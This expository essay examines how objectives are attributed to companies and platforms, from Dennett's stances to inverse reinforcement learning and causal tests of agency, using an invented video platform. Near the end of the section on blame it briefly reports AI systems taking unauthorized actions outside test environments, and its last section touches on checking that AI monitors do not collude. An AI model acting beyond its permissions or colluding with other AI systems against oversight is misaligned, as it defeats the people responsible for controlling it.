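# Attributing Objectives to Corporations, Platforms and Markets

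## What it could mean for a company or platform to have an objective

People often attribute objectives to organizations and to larger systems that no one person controls. Textbooks describe firms as maximizing profit, critics of social media accuse platforms of maximizing engagement, and commentators say that markets pursue growth regardless of what anyone intends. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether such statements can be literally true. Courts and regulators face the same question because they have to decide who is responsible for what a company does.

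A statement about a platform's objective can mean several things. Suppose someone says that a video platform maximizes watch time, the total number of minutes that people spend watching. They may mean that this is the platform's stated objective, which is what the company's leaders say the platform is for. They may instead be referring to the ranking program, which selects and orders the videos each viewer sees. The quantity that engineers write or train this program to increase is the platform's coded objective. The speaker may also mean that managers earn bonuses when watch time rises. Or they may mean that the whole system, including code, staff and advertisers, adjusts to bring watch time back up when circumstances change. This last claim is about the effective objective, which is the objective, if there is one, that best predicts how the whole system responds to such changes.

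An invented case shows how much these can differ. Tarn is a video platform funded by advertising. Its founder sincerely says that it exists to help people learn. Its ranking program orders videos by how many minutes it estimates a given viewer would watch. The engineers who run the program earn a bonus when more people open the app each day. The program starts to recommend ten-hour recordings of rain, which people leave playing overnight. Watch time jumps, but hardly any advertisements run during the recordings, and the sales director complains. Within a month the engineers add a rule that ranks videos with few advertisements lower. Watch time drops, revenue recovers, and nobody removes the rule. Months later, mathematics lectures prove to hold viewers well but earn low advertising rates, so the engineers add a second rule that lowers the lectures too.

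An observer who relied on the founder's speeches would have expected the lectures to rise. One who relied on the original ranking code would have expected the rain to stay on top, and one who relied on the engineers' bonus plan would have expected little change, since neither kind of video affects how many people open the app. Assuming that Tarn pursues advertising revenue gives the right forecast in both episodes, although advertising revenue appears in neither the original code nor the bonus plan. Two episodes are weak evidence, since some objective will fit any record of past behavior. The test is whether this one also predicts what Tarn does next.

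### Objectives, optimizers and proxies

An objective, in the general sense, is a ranking of outcomes that a system's behavior tends to move up. One can write it more precisely as a function that gives every outcome a number, with higher-ranked outcomes getting higher numbers. For Tarn's ranking program, the function is expected minutes watched. For a heating system with its thermostat at 20 degrees, it could be −|T − 20|, which is greatest when the room temperature T is exactly 20. To say that a system "maximizes" its objective literally means that it reaches the highest value open to it. That is a stronger claim than people usually need, and few who say it of a company would defend it.

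An optimizer is a system that steers outcomes toward a high value of some function across a range of starting points and disturbances. The heating system is a small example, because it brings the room to 20 degrees from either 5 or 15, and does so again after someone opens a window. It is harder to say whether Tarn is an optimizer, because it is a sociotechnical system, in which people, software, rules and incentives produce outcomes together. Its ranking program may optimize minutes while the company around it optimizes something else or is not an optimizer at all.

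Minutes watched are also a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. Tarn's engineers would like to know which videos viewers value. They can count minutes instead, but the count includes time when a viewer is asleep. A misaligned optimizer is one whose objective conflicts with the interests of the people it affects or the people its makers meant it to serve. These can be different people, so a platform could do exactly what its shareholders hoped for and still be misaligned with its viewers.

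### Dennett's three stances

The idea of an effective objective rests on prediction, and so does the best-known philosophical account of what it is to have beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) begins with a person who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. The player could take what Daniel Dennett calls the physical stance and work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the calculation is hopeless in practice, and people mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will not respond. The player could instead take the design stance, which ignores the circuits and predicts the move from the program, assuming that every part works as designed. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for their own designers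 to predict in this way.

The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has the goal of winning and has information about the board, and predicting that it will make the most rational move given both. This is riskier than following the program, because it assumes that the design is good as well as intact. The player will not predict a blunder that stems from a weakness in the program.

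In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really wants to win. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the machine explain and predict what it does. He regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic. The machine's opponent does best with the intentional stance, someone redesigning it with the design stance, and someone repairing it with the physical stance. One person can switch among them without contradiction. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further, holding that any system whose behavior is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

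For Dennett, a description in terms of beliefs and desires must add predictive power, which keeps the test from admitting everything. His example is the lectern in a lecture hall, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting above all to remain there. The description fits the lectern's behavior but adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew it would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to match. A thermostat does a little better, though its "beliefs" have so little content that the same mechanism, with other attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

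Dennett also thought that anyone is free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact, whoever is observing. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from physics alone, including the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they see only the physics, they miss the fact that countless other motions would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone describes it. The intentional stance can work without predicting every detail. It will not predict a trader's exact purchases, but it may support great confidence that the trader will not buy utilities today.

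Someone who reads Tarn's ranking code, bonus plan and organization chart is taking the design stance. An advertiser is taking the intentional stance if they predict that Tarn will rank the lectures low because it wants revenue and knows which videos earn it. The advertiser can do this without knowing how Tarn makes decisions internally. If revenue and watch time always rose and fell together, then on Dennett's view there might be no fact about which one Tarn is pursuing, because both interpretations could predict its behavior equally well.

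### Real agents, useful models and fictions

Unlike a chess computer, a company has parts with beliefs and desires of their own. So whenever someone explains what the company did by what it wanted, someone else can offer a rival explanation based on what its members wanted. Three positions have developed in response.

Realists hold that some groups are agents in their own right. Peter French made an early case for this in 1979, which Fourie (2026) summarizes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organizational flow chart and rules for reaching decisions, which turns the intentions and acts of many individuals into a decision of the corporation. Christian List and Philip Pettit give the most developed account. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* defines an agent as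 a system that has beliefs about its environment, has desires or goals, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. The definition doesn't require consciousness or a biological body, so a suitably organized collection of people can meet it. Such a collection is a group agent, which forms and acts on its own beliefs and aims. These may differ from those of its members. List and Pettit think they do differ, mainly because a group that votes on connected questions can be forced into judgments that few of its members hold. Tollefsen's *Groups as Agents* also defends realism and adds that certain groups deserve to be held morally accountable.

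Members of a group agent need not care about its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a physics graduate student whose grant exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student works on rockets, thinks about a career and a mortgage, and has no interest in the race. Many employees likewise carry out their employer's strategy without caring about it.

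This kind of realism does not apply to every collective. List distinguishes corporate attitudes, which belong to an organized group as an agent, from aggregate attitudes, which only summarize what many individuals think. Between them he places common attitudes, which all members hold and know one another to hold, such as the belief that a banknote is worth something. "The markets expect Apple's shares to fall" describes an aggregate attitude and does not imply that the market is an agent, whereas "what Google wants" could be a corporate attitude. People confuse the two because the grammar is the same.

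On the as-if position, speaking of companies as agents is useful, although only individuals are real agents. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) defends this position. In one of Moen's examples, scholars of international relations model a country as "desiring" to cut its defense budget and "believing" that its neighbor will or will not do the same. The model can predict well, and hardly anyone who uses it thinks that a country has a mind. Moen and the realists agree that one should attribute no more mentality to a system than one needs to understand its behavior, but they disagree about whether attributing it to individuals is enough. Moen thinks it is, because individuals decide what comes to a vote and can misstate their views to get the result they prefer. Moen calls the view fictionalism, but "as-if" describes it better because Moen wants to keep the fiction.

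Others want to abandon talk of corporate objectives because they consider it a fiction that hides the people behind it. The word fictionalist fits this position best. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argued that belief in corporate moral agency rests on a misunderstanding of "as-if" intentions. On his account, individuals have conscious minds in which purposes literally reside, while a corporation has purposes only by analogy, or because a legal system has declared that everyone shall treat it as if it had them. Jensen and Meckling (1976) reached a similar view in economics. They complained that their colleagues treated the firm as a "black box" that maximizes profit, with no theory of how the conflicting objectives of the people inside produce that result. They instead saw the firm as a nexus of contracts among individuals. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against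 Corporate Contractualism*, which is hostile to this view, notes that if there is no firm over and above the contracts, an objective function has nothing to belong to. Under the contractual view, the objective instead becomes a duty of managers to maximize the welfare of the shareholders who employ them, and any departure from it counts as a cost.

By Dennett's 1981 standard, a company is a true believer if the intentional stance predicts its behavior reliably and in detail. On this view, there is no further fact to deny by saying that the company only acts as if it had beliefs. Some realists think this standard is too weak because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they hold that a mind must have a point of view, and that being convenient for someone else to treat as a mind when making forecasts is not enough. This dispute doesn't have to be settled to find a company's effective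 objective, which only has to predict behavior. A realist and a fictionalist could agree that the objective of revenue predicts what Tarn does.

### Blame, prediction and intervention

They would disagree about what to do next. Suppose that people want someone to answer for the buried lectures, and that nobody at Tarn set out to bury them. Pettit has argued that individuals are often blamelessly ignorant of how their contributions affect what a company does, so blaming only individuals leaves a shortfall in responsibility, which can be closed by holding the company responsible. He adds that people could otherwise set up companies to do harm for which none of them is fully responsible, and that blaming the company gives shareholders a reason to put checks on its managers. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject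 the shortfall argument. They reply that a bad outcome does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear, and that people who found a company to hide behind are responsible for founding it. The point about founders does not apply to Tarn, where nobody planned the harm, so their reply there has to be that perhaps no one is to blame, which some readers will find hard to accept. Punishing the company also has drawbacks, since the penalty may fall on innocent members while individual wrongdoers go unpunished.

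The same choice arises with AI. Fourie cites security incidents, reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI systems took unauthorized actions outside their test environments. Fourie asks whether the company as a collective or the developers who set up the tests should be responsible for any damage.

Prediction is also at stake. Treating Tarn as one agent saves a lot of work, but it assumes that what Tarn "believes" roughly follows the evidence available to its staff. Moen argued in an earlier article that this assumption can fail. Members who care more about one question than another have reason to misreport their views on the one they care less about. The group can then act on a false belief, and treating it as an agent no longer helps to explain or predict its behavior. If Tarn's sales staff exaggerate how much advertisers dislike lectures, an outsider who reasons from Tarn's interests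 and the true facts about advertisers will mispredict what Tarn does, though someone who knows the sales staff may predict it correctly.

The choice also affects what a reformer would do. Someone who thinks Tarn as a whole pursues revenue will expect little from rewriting the ranking program, because a new rule will soon undo the change, and little from firing the sales director, whose successor will face the same targets. That person would try to change the company's liability, its charter or the way it earns money. Someone who thinks "Tarn wants revenue" only describes what one forceful director wants would replace the director and expect the lectures to come back. The two reformers would predict different results from the same intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see how the rest responds.

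## Inferring an objective from what a system does

The two reformers at Tarn, the invented video platform, would learn little from its founder's speeches. In such cases, many people ignore what an organization's leaders say and infer its purpose from its behavior. Their usual slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does," comes from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who worked on management cybernetics. This field takes ideas about how machines and living things regulate themselves and applies them to organizations.

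### What Beer and Meadows meant

Stafford Beer was production controller of a steelworks before he advised companies and governments, most ambitiously Salvador Allende's government in Chile from 1971 to 1973. He treated an organization as a black box whose function an observer can work out without looking inside. In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) wrote that the purpose of a system is what it does. He said this dictum "stands for bald fact", which he thought a better starting point than good intentions or moral judgments. He also held that it is pointless to credit a system with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve.

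In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), Beer half-jokingly describes waiting so long for his garage to get spare parts that other parts of his car broke down. The manufacturer may have wanted to limit the money tied up in stock, but Beer saw a system for not supplying spare parts. He used the example to show that observers impute purposes to a system, and that different observers can impute different ones. Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, recalled that the biggest confusion of his professional life concerned the purpose of a health system, for which he found as many answers as there were interests involved. Harish Jose, in *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or...*, adds that the observer also chooses which parts belong to the system. People often use Beer's dictum, "the purpose of a system is what it does," to announce a system's one real purpose, but Beer didn't think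 an observer could do that.

In *Thinking in Systems*, the systems theorist Donella Meadows advises anyone who wants to know a system's purpose to watch how it behaves for a while. If a frog turns right, left and then backward, catching a fly each time, its purpose has to do with catching flies, not turning. If a government proclaims its interest in the environment but puts little money or effort into it, protecting the environment is not its purpose. Meadows also allows that a system can have a purpose that nobody intends. Judging from its behavior, she writes, one purpose of a national economy is to keep growing. Similarly, the actions of addicts, dealers, police and governments can add up to widespread addiction, which none of them intends.

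Donella Meadows inferred a system's purpose from its behavior, which includes more than its results. In one of her examples, a frog turns in different directions and catches a fly each time. This is convincing evidence that the frog's purpose is to catch flies, because its movements vary while the result stays the same. In another, a government says it wants to protect the environment but allocates little money to doing so, and Meadows concludes that environmental protection is not its purpose. The budget is evidence of how hard the government is trying, which is separate from results because a government could try hard and still fail.

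### Alexander's objections and the replies

In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out several absurd consequences of reading the dictum literally. It implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients is to cure two-thirds of them, and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide. Alexander argues that the hospital tries to cure everyone, but cancer is hard to cure.

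In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander treats this as a question about prediction. Suppose the hospital expects to cure 70% of its patients next year. If it aims to cure as many as it can, its managers will eventually adopt a cheap and easy policy that raises the rate further. If it aims to cure 66%, they should welcome a plan to bring the rate back down, such as getting one of the doctors to relapse into alcoholism. In reality they would fire whoever proposed it. Both hypotheses fit the past record, but they predict different responses when someone offers the hospital a way to change its results.

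Alexander thinks the negative version is just as wrong. Iran's intelligence agency has repeatedly failed to stop Israel from infiltrating and attacking the country's nuclear program. Someone who assumes the agency is trying to stop Israel will still correctly expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli communications. Without that assumption, Alexander says, there would be no more reason to expect these actions than unrelated ones, such as gardening.

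The buses raise the question of what counts as a side effect. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whom Meadows quotes, thought that people use the phrase for effects they did not foresee or do not want to think about. Alexander replies by imagining a city department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible. People sometimes ride motorcycles along its network of pipes, so the department, like the bus system, produces both emissions and transport. But if someone offered both organizations clean vehicles at no extra cost, only the bus system would have a reason to accept.

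One of Alexander's commenters, Leah Libresco Sargeant, proposed a general test along these lines: whether the system would readily switch to producing the good effect without the bad one. Alexander liked the test but saw a difficulty. A charity might help the poor and also pay its chief executive a high salary. The board, the junior staff and the donors would gladly help the poor just as much without the high salary, but the chief executive would not, and the charity's actions are a compromise among them. The test assumes that somebody can answer for the whole system, and where nobody can, the system may have no single effective objective.

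In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, Aashish Reddy defends a limited version of the dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. Reddy grants that it works badly for hospitals and armies, which face hard problems and determined enemies. It works better where an organization's own incentives produce the outcome, so that a different structure would produce a different one. For example, the leaders of a civil service may sincerely want rapid innovation while the service rewards caution. Reddy would call innovation the leaders' goal, since goals belong to individuals, and would infer the service's purpose from what its structure reliably brings about. Equating the purpose with somebody's goal would also require choosing whose goal counts, and the founders, current leaders and staff may all want different things. Scott Alexander answers that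 "purpose" and "goal" are synonyms, and that one can say the civil service has the goal of rapid change but perverse incentives prevent it.

Much of this disagreement is about a word. There is also a factual question of how the civil service will respond to a bold proposal, and Reddy's approach answers it better than trusting the leaders does. Officials who lose promotions over failed projects will probably turn the proposal down. But that forecast comes from knowing how the service rewards its staff. Someone who knew only that the service had changed little in the past could not tell whether it resisted change or had tried hard to change and been unlucky.

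### Why behavior alone is not enough

The hospital is one case of a general problem, which is that any behavior maximizes some function. Every company maximizes a function that assigns the number 7 to every outcome, because no action could score higher. A company also maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the exact course of events that occurred and 0 to everything else, although nobody could have written that function down in advance.

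Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the problem formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which says how good each state of the world is, and looks for the behavior that earns the most reward over time. The inverse problem starts with the behavior and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell first made it as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows exactly how actions affect the world, knows what the system does in every state, and knows that it never makes a mistake. Let V be the value of a state, meaning the total reward the system can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward function then fits the behavior if, in every state,

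expected V after the observed action ≥ expected V after any other action.

Once the behavior is fixed, V is a linear function of the rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities, usually with infinitely many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them. If two reward functions satisfy them, so does any weighted sum with positive weights. For Tarn, if watch time and revenue could each explain everything it does, so could any mixture of them. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by preferring simple rewards and rewards that made the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. These preferences are reasonable, but they come from the observer rather than the behavior.

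The problem gets worse if the system can make mistakes, as every company does. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior the two produce together. The same behavior could come from a perfect planner that maximizes one reward, a planner that minimizes the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores its reward. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that absurd combinations like these can be about as simple as any that produce the behavior. So the observer has to assume something about which actions are mistakes.

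When Tarn makes its mathematics lectures hard to find, it could be pursuing revenue competently or pursuing education very badly. If the two accounts agreed about everything Tarn would ever do, observation could not distinguish them, and someone who only wanted forecasts would not need to choose between them. Someone who wanted to reform Tarn would need to choose, because hiring more capable engineers should make the lectures easier to find if Tarn is pursuing education and harder to find if it is pursuing revenue.

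### What makes an attribution informative

Attributing an objective to a system can still be informative, provided that the attribution rules out some behavior. If Tarn pursues revenue, for example, it will not promote videos that it knows will lose money. Saying that Tarn pursues "its own interests" rules out nothing until the speaker specifies those interests, and a speaker who specifies them only after seeing what Tarn does can make the claim fit any behavior.

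An informative attribution also has to predict better than rival descriptions, including those that mention no objective. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three cases taken from Dennett. Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, but the claim that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain this path. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description of the neural network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the hypothesis that the program wants to win takes a few words.

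The attribution should also hold when something obstructs the system. Beer's 1989 paper borrows Gerd Sommerhoff's idea of directive correlation, in which a disturbance changes the system's circumstances and also provokes a response that fits the change, so the system still reaches the same outcome. Tarn did something like this when it added a rule against the rain recordings and revenue recovered. The system doesn't have to succeed. The Iranian agency fails, but it presumably looks for another method when one stops working.

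Persistence alone is not enough to attribute an objective to a system. A river flows around a fallen tree and still reaches the sea, but we can predict its course better from gravity and the shape of the land than from a desire to get there. For a company, the competing explanation is often a list of habits. Describing Tarn by its existing rules requires a new rule for every new kind of video, while the revenue hypothesis already covers videos that Tarn has never had to rank.

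### Measuring the advantage

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison with rivals into a calculation. They call a system a device if its description is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if its description is a function that it tries to maximize. An observer starts with a 50% probability for each and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the behavior averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over all the devices. In the most general version, the observer gives each device a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in its description, so complicated devices start at a disadvantage.

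Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, where a triangle moves among walls and four colored balloons. A device chooses its next move from the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, which gives about 10^14 different devices. An agent tries to reach a particular balloon and takes the best step toward it except for some proportion of errors. It is easy to describe the triangle as a device if it follows the walls, and as an agent if it keeps taking the shortest route to the red balloon. In the experiments, the calculation classified some behaviors as those of devices and others as those of agents. A triangle that changed goals could still count as an agent as long as it did so rarely.

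The result depends on which devices and goals the observer lists, so Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective. The observer can use it to choose which kind of description to prefer, but it doesn't measure how strongly the system pursues a particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It scores how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

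Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right. Let U be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. To get predictions from U without assuming a perfect mouse, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a mouse could have and, for each, take the most random behavior that achieves it. This avoids building in assumptions beyond the level of success. For a single decision, the probability of choosing d in situation s is then proportional to

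exp(β × expected U given d and s),

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes. One picks the β that best predicts the real mouse, takes the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtracts the same figure for random guessing.

If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, which gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing between two directions gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

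This score rules out some trivial objectives. A system scores zero for the function that assigns 7 to everything, because assuming that the system pursues it predicts the system's decisions no better than random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. Tarn might promote swimming videos whenever ice cream sales are high, but it would score zero for ice cream sales if its rankings didn't affect them. Multiplying U by a constant doesn't change the score.

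However, the constant can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a system that does worse than chance could be given a negative score. But this fix assumes in advance that the mouse is not trying to reach the cheese and consistently getting it wrong. They also extend the measure to cases where the observer does not know U and searches a class of utility functions, as when someone suspects that a content recommender is influencing users' preferences in an unknown direction. The observer must keep the class small, because one that contained every function of situations and decisions would give the highest score to any system that behaves predictably.

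*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. It finds conceptual and technical problems in the earlier paper's definition and in attempts to find goals by examining a model's internal states. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The score does depend on which variables, candidate objectives and standard of comparison the observer chooses. But two observers who make the same choices will calculate the same score from the same behavior, and they can publish those choices for others to dispute. For a company, a large part of the choice is which causal model of the group to use.

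### Ten decisions at Tarn

A calculation shows how much an outsider can learn from behavior when comparing only two hypotheses. One is that Tarn ranks videos to increase advertising revenue, and the other is that it ranks them to increase watch time. The outsider finds ten ranking decisions on which the hypotheses disagree, such as whether to promote a short product review that earns a lot per minute over a long lecture that earns little. Suppose each hypothesis, if true, predicts any one decision correctly 80% of the time. Eight of the ten decisions match the revenue hypothesis, and two match the watch-time hypothesis.

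If Tarn pursues revenue, the probability of this record is 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0067. If it pursues watch time, the probability is 0.2^8 × 0.8^2, or about 0.0000016. The ratio is

(0.8 / 0.2)^(8 − 2) = 4^6 = 4,096.

Each decision that favors revenue multiplies the odds that the objective is revenue rather than watch time by four, and each that favors watch time divides them by four. Seven of the eight decisions favor revenue and one favors watch time, so together they multiply the odds by 4^6, or 4,096. An outsider who began by thinking watch time a hundred times as likely as revenue would end up thinking revenue about 41 times as likely as watch time.

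The ratio of 4,096 is valid only if the ten decisions are independent. If all eight decisions in favor of revenue followed from one rule, while the other two were separate choices, there would be one independent decision for revenue and two for watch time. The ratio would then fall to 1/4, which favors watch time.

The calculation also assumes an error rate. If Tarn's staff were worse at judging watch time than revenue, so that the watch-time hypothesis erred 40% of the time, the ratio would be about 28. At 80%, the ratio would be exactly 1, because a company that pursues watch time and usually gets it wrong behaves just like one that pursues revenue and usually gets it right. This is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Orseau and colleagues' formula, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, would give both hypotheses the same probability here, 1 in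 495. It can distinguish goals in the grid world because there are four possible moves, so a triangle that misses the best one could be making any of the other three.

The calculation also considers only two hypotheses. Tossing a coin for each decision would produce this exact record with probability 1/1,024, and the revenue hypothesis makes the record only about seven times as likely. The logarithm of that advantage is 1.93, ten times the mouse's score. So the large ratio mostly reflects how badly the watch-time hypothesis did. Suppose a third hypothesis, such as that Tarn favors whatever its largest advertiser sells, had correctly predicted all ten decisions. Assuming the same 20% error rate, it would beat the revenue hypothesis by 16 to 1. That fit would not be impressive if someone thought of the hypothesis only after seeing the decisions, because ten choices between two options can turn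 out in just 1,024 ways and people can always invent a story that fits the one that occurred.

Finally, the outsider must not have picked the decisions for their results. If they found the ten cases by reading complaints from creators whose videos earned too little to be promoted, most of the decisions would favor revenue even if the platform pursued watch time. Outsiders who study real platforms face the same difficulty, since the companies control most of the evidence. A better way to study Tarn would be to write down what each hypothesis predicts for the next ten new kinds of video, and then count all ten.

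## Causal tests for a collective agent

A record of past decisions shows only how Tarn behaved in the circumstances it met. Changing those circumstances would reveal more. Suppose advertisers began to pay more for mathematics lectures than for product reviews. If Tarn ranks videos to earn revenue, it should rank the lectures higher once its staff hear about the new prices. If the rule against lectures has become a habit, their ranking will stay the same.

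*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is also "optimal", in that no other shape would stop more water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock for an agent.

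### Causal diagrams and mechanisms

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first, while holding the rest fixed, would change the second. In their introduction to the subject, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a sprinkler and a lawn. Turning on the sprinkler makes the grass greener, but making the grass greener does not turn on the sprinkler, so the only arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass.

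This diagram doesn't show why the lawn's owner, Mr Jones, uses the sprinkler. To include his reason, we give each variable a second node for its mechanism, the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of the grass is how it responds to water, and the mechanism of the sprinkler is Mr Jones's watering policy. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues imagine replacing the lawn with grass that needs less water. Mr Jones would probably water less, so an arrow runs from the grass's mechanism to his policy. This arrow points the opposite way from the one between sprinkler and grass, and such arrows are the sign of an agent. The arrow appears only if Mr Jones knows about the new grass before he settles on a policy.

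Kenton and colleagues work through a small example with a mouse on an icy floor. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

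and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

The mouse's policy responds both to the ice and to the cheese. To find out which one it cares about for its own sake, the experimenter can make the cheese equally likely to turn up wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, because its own position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The same method could separate watch time from revenue at Tarn. Suppose every advertiser switched to a fixed monthly fee, so that minutes watched no longer affected revenue. If viewers' tastes then changed, Tarn would still adjust its rankings to hold their attention if it valued watch time for its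 own sake, but would have no reason to if it wanted only revenue.

The definition awkwardly implies that a thermostat is not an agent on its own. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the policy is frozen once training ends. By this standard Tarn's ranking program is not an agent if nobody updates it, because it would have gone on recommending ten-hour recordings of rain, but the program and its engineers together may be one.

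Mechanisms can also reveal an influence that an ordinary diagram hides. Everitt and colleagues proposed training a content recommender to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Their diagram seemed to confirm this. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how it influences people, which makes that influence goal-directed under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

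### When several agents count as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend this approach to groups. They start with a detailed model of the members and a simpler model that replaces them with one agent. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Like Dennett, they ask only whether the attribution predicts behavior, so the members need not share an intention or even know about one another.

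The modeler first matches each variable in the simple model to the variables it stands for in the detailed model. A value mapping, τ, then translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and an intervention mapping, ω, translates changes to the members' mechanisms into changes to the simple model's mechanisms. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives an easy case. If an advertisement affects every voter in a group equally, a model can replace the individual voters with the group's vote total without losing anything.

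The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

probabilities of τ(outcomes) after y = probabilities of simple outcomes after ω(y).

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes this kind of condition as two routes that must lead to the same result. At Tarn, the detailed model might contain the engineers, the sales director and the bonus plan. The first route is to double the advertising rates for lectures in this model, work out who complains to whom, and record the final ranking. The second is to tell a single revenue-seeking agent that the rates have doubled and record its ranking. If the two rankings agree for this and every other intervention that ω covers, the one-agent model is an abstraction of the company. Jørgensen and colleagues call the abstraction strong if every intervention on the simple model also corresponds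 to some intervention on the detailed one.

In either model, an agent is a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function, usually by picking the policy with the highest expected utility, given everything else. Any mechanism does this for a constant utility function, so Jørgensen and colleagues define a non-trivial agent as one whose behavior differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes a rock but is still a weak requirement. A company that changed its prices with the phases of the moon would be a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function, if the model included the moon. To make an interesting claim about a company, one has to name a more specific utility function.

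Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' mechanisms respond to nothing. Suppose a committee's members each vote by a rule that never changes with circumstances, but the simple model gives the committee one policy in good times and another in bad times. If the abstraction is strong, some intervention in the detailed model produces the good times and another produces the bad times. The members follow the same rules under both, so translating their behavior into the simple model gives the same policy twice, which contradicts the supposition. The proof also assumes that the translation preserves every distinction in the information the group acts on. Otherwise a change in that information could look like a change of policy.

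Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help show that AI systems meant to check one another are not colluding. The proposition rules out little for companies, because employees respond to pay and orders, and it does not apply to a group with even one responsive member. It also does not imply that a group with responsive members is an agent.

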